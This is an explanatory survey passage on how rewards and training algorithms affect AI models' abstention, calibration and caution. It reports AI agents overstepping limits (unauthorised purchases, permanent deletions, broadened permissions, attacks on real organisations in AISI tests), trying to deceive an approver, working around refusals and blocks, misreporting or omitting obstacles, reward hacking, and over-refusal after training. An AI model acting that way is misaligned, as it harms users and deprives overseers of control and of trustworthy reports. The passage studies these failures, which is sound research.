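Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such rewards sustain hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. Their argument covers tests as well as training, and in 2026 they published *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* in *Nature*.

A test that doesn't penalize wrong answers can favor models that guess. For example, if two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions, one might answer "I don't know" to the other 30 and score 70, while the second guesses, gets 6 of them right, and scores 76. A developer who chooses the higher score would pick the second model, even though it gave 24 false answers and the first gave none. If each wrong answer lost a point, the first model would still score 70, but the second would score 52.

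Kalai and colleagues propose grading with a confidence threshold *t*. A wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, in line with the earlier threshold formula, while a right answer still earns 1 and abstaining still earns 0.

### Fewer refusals after training

If the argument is right, training on checkable answers should make models less likely to say "I don't know", even when a question has no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), using four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then gave them unanswerable questions. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

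Refusal rates fell for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three refused 1% or fewer after training.

The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing to answer those. Another language model created the unanswerable problems by altering ordinary ones, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. The table compares models trained with and without these problems.

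| Model | Refuses unanswerable word problems | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model learned to refuse reliably only when at least 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. The four models lost 3 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on a harder test of 40 competition problems.

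There is some evidence of the same decline in larger models. Training a model to reason often makes it worse at abstaining, according to AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) tested two DeepSeek models that share a base model. On one set of unanswerable questions, DeepSeek-V3 refused 31.2%, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, refused 9.1%. R1 was more accurate on the answerable questions, at 83.4% against 77.5%. V3 had its own further training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, and both models are now old.

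### "I don't know" or "this has no answer"?

The reward that Shi and colleagues used doesn't quite ask the model to admit ignorance. Let *u* be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and let *a* be the model's chance of solving it if it does have an answer. Guessing earns (1 − *u*)*a* on average and refusing earns *u*, so refusing is better when

$$u>(1-u)\,a$$

If the model is certain that a problem has an answer, *u* is 0 and it should guess, however hard the problem is. Saying "I don't know" is rewarded only if the problem is faulty.

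The formula also helps to explain why the share of unanswerable problems matters. If a model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, *u* is the unanswerable share of the training data. When that share is 1%, the model should refuse only problems that it has about a 1% chance or less of solving. The cut-off rises to 11% when the share is 10%, and to 43% when it is 30%. When half the problems are unanswerable, refusing everything is at least as good as any other policy. A model that can spot a missing number does much better than this, but while it is learning to do so, a larger share of unanswerable problems pushes it harder towards refusing. In the experiment, raising the share from zero to a half cut Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45%.

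Liang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a reward that depends on whether the question is answerable. On unanswerable questions, saying "I don't know" earns 0.3, and correctly explaining what is missing earns another 0.7. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" loses 1.

That last penalty stops the model from refusing too much, but it also makes admitting ignorance score worse than giving a false answer. To maximize expected reward, a model with no chance of solving a problem should make up an answer unless it thinks the problem is more likely than not to be unanswerable. If it can't explain what is missing, it should refuse only when it is at least 77% sure that the problem is unanswerable.

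Their results show why one has to measure refusals on both kinds of question:

| Version of the 3-billion-parameter model | Refuses unanswerable questions | Refuses answerable questions | Answers answerable questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Full training | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
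| Full training, no penalty for refusing answerable questions | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |

The original model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its refusals did not indicate caution. After the full training, it refused unanswerable questions more than three times as often as answerable ones. Removing the penalty raised both refusal rates by similar amounts, so it mostly made the model refuse more in general rather than more selectively.

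Liang and colleagues say that their training preserves performance on answerable questions, and the trained model does perform better on them than the original model. But it answered 57.2% of them correctly, compared with 67.5% after the same training without unanswerable questions. For every 100 answerable questions, including unanswerable ones in the training added about 20 refusals, which on balance replaced 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones. So the model was somewhat better than chance at refusing questions it would have got wrong, but it also refused many it could have answered.

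### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

Designers can also let the model answer every question and reward it for stating how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues train a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, while a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.81.

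The reward has two terms, so one might worry that the model would sacrifice accuracy to make its confidence easier to get right. Damani and colleagues prove that it has no reason to. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\big(1-(1-q)^2\big)-(1-p)\,q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model therefore does best to state *p* as its confidence, because any other value lowers the expected reward by the square of its difference from *p*. When the model states *p*, its expected reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so it should choose the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it claims certainty.

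The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of these questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on questions from the same source and on six unfamiliar sets covering mathematics, science, trivia and common sense.

They measured calibration by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and comparing each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If a model's stated confidence is always 90% and 60% of its answers are right, its calibration error is 0.30.

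| Training | Accuracy, familiar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Brier term added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, ordinary training reduced the calibration error, but only because the model got more answers right. A model that claimed certainty every time and was wrong 37% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.37. On unfamiliar questions, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

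A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell which questions it is likely to get wrong. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time would have no calibration error if it gave every answer 62% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.50 after ordinary training and improved to 0.69 with the Brier term, but the model still often gave a wrong answer more confidence than a right one.

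Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, rather than from having the model analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence. Asking the ordinarily trained model to do this analysis lowered its calibration error on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers told the model trained with the Brier term to skip the analysis, its error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09.

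This reward doesn't teach the model to abstain, though. A model that states its confidence honestly has an expected reward of *p*², which is never negative, so it would have no reason to abstain even if it could do so for a reward of 0. Someone else has to use the stated confidence to make the system cautious, for instance by building a medical application that shows an answer only if that confidence is above 80%.

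### A reward that pays for giving up

The two approaches are closely related. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that one can build rewards for honest confidence by adding up the scores from many of the quizzes that Kalai and colleagues propose, each with its own threshold. Stating a confidence of 70% is then equivalent to answering in every quiz with a threshold below 70% and abstaining in the rest.

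The reward with the Brier term is one of these sums. To get it, give the quiz with threshold *t* a weight of 2(1 − *t*). A right answer with 70% confidence earns

$$\int_0^{0.7}2(1-t)\,dt=0.91$$

and a wrong one loses 0.49, just as in the formula above.

Small changes to the reward can break this. If the designers double the Brier term, the expected reward with honest confidence becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. The model can then do better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence near 0, which earns about 0. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithm of the probability causes the same problem whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

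Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they observed it when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the doubled Brier term on questions with missing paragraphs. Accuracy was lower than after training on right answers alone, at 53% rather than 63% on easy questions, 23% rather than 43% on medium ones, and 10% rather than 21% on hard ones. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

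Whether this is a fault depends on what the designers wanted. The doubled Brier term in effect rewards the model for abstaining when its chance of being right is below 50%, and a model that writes "Unknown" in those cases is cautious. But the reward is the same for "Unknown" and for an invented answer with zero confidence, and only "Unknown" is safe if the reader ignores the confidence. If designers want abstention, it would be clearer to offer it as a separate option.

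On one set of mathematics problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero. A model trained on right answers alone had solved 53% of the easy problems in this set. Since it solved fewer than half of the problems overall, a model that couldn't tell the easy ones from the hard ones would have received more reward by giving up on all of them. The hot stove effect may have made this worse, because a model that stops trying gets no feedback showing that it has become good enough to try. On another set of problems, the doubled term had almost no effect, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong, so training doesn't always exploit a faulty incentive.

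Rewards that are sound in theory can still differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues ordered several rewards by this difference, and the confidence of the trained models mostly followed the same order. Models rewarded only for right answers were the most overconfident. Designers who worry more about overconfidence can choose a reward that penalizes it more, but the most extreme of these reduced accuracy on the easy problems in the difficult mathematics set from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it gave the model no reason to answer worse.

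### When the algorithm undoes the reward

Even a well-designed reward can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. Many developers train reasoning models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

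Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of events with uncertain outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to whatever then happened. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability. (The model had no separate answer to give, so it couldn't gain by giving a wrong one.)

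Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the group contains two predictions, 80% and 95%.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 95% minus reward for saying 80% | +0.17 | −1.39 | −0.14 |
| GRPO's signal for saying 95% | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The expected reward is correctly higher for 80% than for 95%, because the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gain. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every difference into +1 or −1, whatever its size. A rare large loss then counts no more than a frequent small gain, so GRPO pushes the model towards 95% and then beyond it, since the higher prediction scores better whenever the event happens.

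Bereket and Leskovec first showed this in a simulation with 20 kinds of event, each with its own probability. After training with GRPO, the model predicted 1% for every event with a true probability below one half and 99% for every event above it, the lowest and highest values it could state. The calibration error was 0.239, but only 0.002 when GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation. Two other algorithms that don't use this division also had low errors. The error was 0.005 for PPO and 0.002 for RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

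The same happened when they trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on data from real biological experiments. The model had to predict whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect a particular measurement in cells. The calibration error was 0.292 with GRPO and at most 0.040 with the other methods. All the methods were about equally good at predicting which outcome was more likely, so a developer who looked only at accuracy wouldn't have noticed the poor calibration.

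This failure comes from the estimate that GRPO uses for training, not from expected reward as an objective. The model moved away from the policy with the highest expected reward because GRPO shrank the losses that should have made it careful. Damani and colleagues had removed the division from their version of GRPO, as had Tan and colleagues, so their good results don't show that the same rewards would work with the standard version.

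### Giving several answers

An unsure model could also list several possible answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average of the three Brier scores.

They tested it on medical cases in which the symptoms fit several diseases. A typical response gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. The trained model found more of the plausible diagnoses than a model trained to give one answer and sampled three times. The confidence in its first answer had a calibration error of only 0.01, but that answer was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the model trained to give a single answer with a confidence.

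The method worked less well on questions with missing paragraphs, where fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer. The model's three confidences should then have added up to much less than 1, to allow for the right answer not being on the list, but they tended to add up to 1. The calibration error of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model that gave only one answer.

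The model would have earned more reward by stating lower confidences, but Puri and colleagues found that it didn't explore enough during reinforcement learning to discover this. They trace its high confidences to its state before that training began.

### Does the caution carry over to new questions?

In these experiments, training on expected reward made models cautious when the payoffs rewarded caution and the algorithm reflected those payoffs accurately. The earlier trivia experiment, in which one payoff determined whether a model guessed or abstained, fits this pattern. It is less clear how far the caution extends beyond the kinds of question used in training.

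Shi and colleagues report that, after training only on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. They take this as a sign that the model reasons about the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused most questions outside mathematics, answerable or not, would have got the same result. Ruling that out would require testing the model on answerable factual questions.

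Liang and colleagues gave their model a multiple-choice test that it had never seen in training. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while refusals of answerable ones rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. This is good evidence that some caution carried over, though the effect was much smaller than on their main test. Reinforcement learning alone did not produce this effect, because the model had first learned to copy example refusals from several subjects.

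The confidence training of Damani and colleagues partly carried over to unfamiliar questions. The trained model's calibration error on them was about half that of the untrained model, but still seven times as high as on familiar questions. Its ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones hardly declined, from 0.69 to 0.68. This suggests that its confidence still reflected which questions were harder, but that the overall level didn't match how often it was right. When the researchers asked the same unfamiliar question repeatedly, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

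Language models may have an advantage over the digit reader, because they have read many examples of people saying that they don't know, while nothing in the digit reader's training linked unfamiliar pictures with asking for help. Liang and colleagues found that putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them a refusal, raised the 3-billion-parameter model's refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2% without further training. Refusals of answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 23.2%. The model therefore already had much of the ability, and the reward may mainly affect whether the model uses it. But the same examples didn't make a 7-billion-parameter model refuse more often, so examples in the prompt aren't a reliable substitute for training.

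## Do AI agents hold back when unsure what they are allowed to do?

A person can check a language model's guess at an answer, but when the model works as an agent, with tools that send messages, edit files or buy things, it may act before anyone looks. An agent can also be unsure about things that a quiz doesn't test. If told to tidy a shared folder, it may know how to delete the old files but not whether the user wants them gone, has the right to delete them, or could get them back. It can ask or stop instead.

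### Why finishing can pay better than asking

Developers can train agents with the same kind of checkable reward they use for reasoning models, such as 1 if the agent's code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.

Let *p* be the agent's probability that a step is allowed. Finishing the task is worth 1, asking costs *c* in lost time, and a forbidden step does damage *H*. If the answer to the question is no, the agent can't finish. Going ahead is then worth 1 − (1 − *p*)*H* on average and asking is worth *p* − *c*, so asking is better than going ahead when

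$$(1-p)(H-1)>c$$

With *c* = 0.05 and *H* = 6, the agent should ask when it sees more than a 1% chance that the step is forbidden. If the reward leaves out the damage, *H* is zero in training, and the agent should never ask. It should also never ask if the reward includes a penalty for damage but developers rarely detect the damage. For example, if they catch one forbidden step in ten, the average penalty for such a step is 0.6, which is less than the agent earns by finishing. And if nobody answers questions during training, asking only wastes time.

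McLean, Lee and colleagues would treat this as a familiar problem. In *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2026), they argue that AI agents face exactly the situation that reinforcement learning formalised decades ago: an agent receives observations and feedback on its progress, and takes actions whose consequences may come much later. On their view, the failures of today's agents have the same structure as failures that researchers already know, and the existing work on safe reinforcement learning offers principled ways to diagnose and address them. (Mohammedalamen, who led the work on the digit reader, is one of them.)

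The calculation also applies to these agents, since it doesn't depend on whether the agent is a language model. But that doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused their behaviour. Unlike the digit reader, a language model has also learned from human text how people read instructions, and developers can change what it does by rewriting its instructions.

### How often do agents ask?

Researchers usually test this by removing a detail from a clear task and giving the agent a way to ask for it. *LHAW* (2026) does this for long tasks. The agent gets the incomplete instructions and can question a tool that has the original ones. The benchmark records how often agents ask, how many questions they ask and how much each question improves the result. One of its studies changes how large a downside the agent believes asking has, which amounts to varying *c*.

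*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used tasks from this benchmark to test three models in a simulated company. Each model worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then the agent had spent nearly half the task acting on a guess, which matters much more if it was sending letters than if it was drafting them.

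All three models are now old. Every session also had something missing, so we can't tell from the rates whether an agent notices gaps or just asks a lot.

Training can make a model ask more selectively. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only prompts either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. So they trained a model with two extra rewards. The first is a bonus or penalty at the end that depends on whether the query was ambiguous. The second rewards each question according to how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer, as estimated by a separate, fixed model. If a reply raises that probability from 10% to 60%, the logarithm rises by about 1.8, while a vague question whose reply leaves it at 10% earns nothing from this second reward.

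Their 7-billion-parameter model beat the strongest outside method, which used a larger model, on three sets of questions. This supports the view that the right reward can teach a model to ask for clarification. But the tasks involved answering questions rather than taking actions, and the designers needed to know in advance which queries were ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar measure to agents that use tools, and still describes their ability to seek clarification as underdeveloped.

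### Actions that nobody can undo

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, includes a case in which the agent is told to archive a copy of one file and then permanently delete everything in the documents folder. The jump from one file to the whole folder suggests a mistake in the instructions. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was permanent.

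This is a single case chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. It's also unclear whether the agent was reckless. It had a direct instruction to delete the files and may have estimated the chance of a mistake as practically zero, in which case even a heavy penalty for wrongful deletion wouldn't have made it ask for confirmation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does give rates. OpenAI tested agents in realistic e-mail, messaging, browsing and sales applications. It deliberately gave them tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely. In some runs, the agent's instructions included a confirmation policy, which told it when to stop and get the user's approval. The table compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

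| Unwanted outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The rate for one kind of outcome can be higher than the overall rate, presumably because it covers only the tasks that test for it.)

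The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths, which shows that Sol could stop and ask. Without the policy, it often didn't do so before making a purchase. Astra held back in most cases without being reminded.

OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow the policy, so the improvement is good evidence that training can produce this kind of care, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. OpenAI made changes ranging from the text used in early training to how it grades behaviour during reinforcement learning, and comparing two finished models can't separate the effects of these changes. The table also counts only bad outcomes, so an agent that asked for approval before every click would score perfectly even though it was timid rather than cautious.

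In two more of OpenAI's tests, the agent had just been refused permission, so there was much less doubt about what it was allowed to do. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. When a second model had reviewed the action and blocked it, Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on them. The warnings were mostly about low-stakes matters, and OpenAI ran the tests without outer safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

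OpenAI also says that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other tasks, which puts some of *H* back into the reward. To test whether the effect of this training carries over, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard security puzzles, each with a forbidden shortcut planted beside it. At maximum effort, Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned puzzle in only 1.3% of runs. Some of this restraint may be a response to the test itself, because Astra's written reasoning often mentioned the possibility that the puzzle was deliberately impossible.

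### When silence counts as permission

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with each model taking over at the last step. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra gave the helper far broader permissions than the job needed, turned off approval for individual actions and put it on a schedule, all without asking.

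OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding to eagerness to finish and to reading instructions too permissively, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". An agent that reads instructions this way sets *p* close to 1 for any action they don't mention, so it never becomes unsure enough to ask, however large the penalty for a mistake. A larger penalty helps only if the agent sees the risk. Otherwise, the agent needs more accurate beliefs about what people allow.

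Better beliefs may not be enough to make agents hold back either. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) argues that language models' judgements about safety do not govern what they do as agents. If so, some agents take steps that the same model would call unsafe if asked.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when their environment blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was told to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the benchmark came with instructions for participants to publish theirs, and the model published its results.

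Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI says this was because they were less persistent and failed to find a way out, so some of their apparent caution was lack of ability.

Long tasks also increase the risk of overstepping, even if an agent is no bolder at each step. An agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of overstepping at each action does so in about 1% of tasks with ten actions and 63% of tasks with a thousand. The chance per action may also rise during a task if the agent forgets a limit, in which case it oversteps without being unsure. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as tasks went on, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer.

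OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further and added monitoring that follows each task from start to finish. It then restored limited access and reported no serious breach over the next several weeks.

### Attacks on real and simulated targets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a more serious case. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026 in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found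 no resulting harm.

The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and, according to OpenAI, named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain what they could use the internet for. AISI lists this omission as one of the causes. Another was a set-up mistake that, in a number of runs, made the agent believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. An agent that believes this expects no reward for staying within its limits. But some agents exceeded their limits even when they had everything they needed.

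AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it usually does when measuring a model's capabilities. AISI can't say for certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

Other incidents began in similar ways. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that agents from one of OpenAI's security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during tests for Anthropic.

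AISI then simulated this situation, again with the filters switched off. Other language models produced all the responses, and the models being tested could not reach any real system. Help Net Security reported in September that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. This reverses the order in OpenAI's workplace tests, where Astra was much the safer model, so a good score in one setting is poor evidence about the other.

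OpenAI's card includes earlier AISI results that directly test how Astra acts when limits are unclear. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in bounds, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. The 12% differs from the 29.2% published later, so the two figures must cover different runs or count different outcomes.

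So Astra nearly always obeyed a clear limit. But the comparison doesn't test caution alone, because an explicit ban both makes the limit clearer and makes the action less likely to be allowed. The Decoder reports another AISI test in which five models used shortcuts or prohibited actions in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, despite clear rules.

### Asking and then going ahead anyway

Astra showed signs of doubt when the limits were unclear. In a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, it always considered what was in scope in its written reasoning. It tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply with instructions to use its best judgement. In 27% of cases Astra went ahead even though it had received only automatic messages, which it had sometimes already recognised as automatic.

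A reply that is the same whatever the agent asks contains no information about permission. By Bayes' rule, Astra should have been as unsure after the reply as before it, and it still had to choose between going ahead and stopping. With the earlier payoffs, where a forbidden step does damage of 6, going ahead is worth more than stopping only if the agent is at least 83% sure the step is allowed. An agent can therefore ask often and still be reckless. In these simulations, the only model that asked was also the one that attacked most often.

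Astra may also have gone ahead because it often considered the possibility that its environment was simulated, which was true. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the systems aren't real, these runs are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. AISI is studying this further. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped. Those agents may have been certain, in which case a penalty for uncertainty would not have held them back.

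In late September OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. OpenAI also temporarily paused training its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's summary of the tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Those omissions matter for caution because a user who doesn't hear about an obstacle can't tell the agent whether to stop there.

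## Does modelling uncertainty explicitly produce better caution?

An agent trained on expected reward takes its uncertainty into account only where training happened to reward it for doing so. A penalty for harming real systems, for example, won't hold back an agent that is certain it is in a simulation. Designers can instead give the agent an estimate of what it doesn't know and a rule for responding to that estimate. This works only if the estimate covers the right kind of uncertainty and the rule makes the agent more cautious when that uncertainty is high.

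### Caring about the worst outcomes

One common rule replaces the average return with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst outcomes only. The designers choose a share α, such as the worst 5%, and the agent maximises

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R \text{ is among the worst share } \alpha \text{ of outcomes}\big]$$

Take the icy bend from the beginning, where the car skids once in fifty passes and a skid reduces reward by 100. Suppose that driving fast earns 10 without a skid and −90 with one, which is 8 on average, while slowing down always earns 7. A risk-neutral car keeps its speed. With α = 5%, the worst outcomes are all the skids, which make up 2% of passes, plus another 3% of passes without a skid. Their average is

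$$\frac{0.02\times(-90)+0.03\times 10}{0.05}=-30$$

so the car slows down. It would do the same for any α below two-thirds. With α = 1, CVaR is just the ordinary average.

To calculate CVaR, an agent needs the whole distribution of returns. Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the probabilities of different returns for each action, not only the average return.

That distribution describes chance but not the agent's ignorance. Charpentier and colleagues list distributional methods among those that mostly measure aleatoric uncertainty. A car that has taken the bend only ten times has an 82% chance of not having skidded yet. If it hasn't, a distribution fitted to those ten passes would put every return at 10, so the CVaR would also be 10 and the car would keep its speed. After thousands of passes, the prediction would include the skids and the car would slow down,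 so it is likely to be least cautious when it has the least experience.

### Averse to chance or averse to ignorance

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis separate the two kinds of risk in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has a belief ξ (xi), which gives a probability ξ(μ) to each environment μ that it might be in. It also has a function *U* that bends downwards, like the square root used earlier, so that losses count for more than equal gains. The two objectives differ in where they apply *U*:

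$$\text{Aleatoric: }\ \max_\pi \sum_\mu \xi(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[U(R)\big]$$

$$\text{Epistemic: }\ \max_\pi \sum_\mu \xi(\mu)\,U\big(\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[R]\big)$$

The aleatoric objective applies *U* to every possible return. The epistemic objective first averages the returns within each environment and then applies *U* to those averages, so only differences between environments count as risk.

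Suppose the agent thinks two environments are equally likely. Option A pays 2 or 0 on a fair coin toss in both environments. Option B always pays 2 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The paper uses exponential functions for *U*, such as *U*(*x*) = −*e*<sup>−*x*</sup>. The table gives the guaranteed reward that the agent would consider as good as each option.

| Objective | Option A | Option B |
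|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 |
| Aleatoric risk aversion | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Epistemic risk aversion | 1 | 0.57 |

Only the epistemic objective distinguishes the two options. It ranks A higher because A is worth 1 on average in every environment the agent might be in. But it gives no weight to the risk from the coin toss, so an agent that follows it would choose A over a sure 0.9, whereas an agent with the aleatoric objective would take the 0.9.

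Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe the aleatoric objective as sensitive only to randomness within the environments. In this example it is also sensitive to ignorance about which environment the agent is in, since the agent would give up B for a sure 0.6. But the objective counts that ignorance the same way as randomness, so it can't make the agent more averse to ignorance than to chance.

The epistemic objective passes the test for caution because the agent switches from A to B only when it is at least 73% sure that it is in the first environment, whereas a risk-neutral agent switches at 50%. But if the agent is wrongly certain that it is in the first environment, it expects a sure 2 from B and gets 0 every time it chooses it. Neither objective guards against this, because both take the agent's belief as given.

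### Planning for the worst environment in a set

An agent may have no reasonable way to assign probabilities to the environments, as with the car that nobody has weighed. A robust Markov decision process doesn't need them. The designers specify a set 𝓜 of possible environments, and the agent looks for the policy that does best in whichever of them is worst for it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\ J_M(\pi)$$

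One can think of this as a game in which the agent picks its actions and an opponent then picks the probabilities of the outcomes. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one of two states. The allowed range is 0.5 to 0.8 for the first state's probability and 0.2 to 0.4 for the second's. The opponent can't pick less than 0.6 for the first, because the second can't exceed 0.4 and the two must add up to 1.

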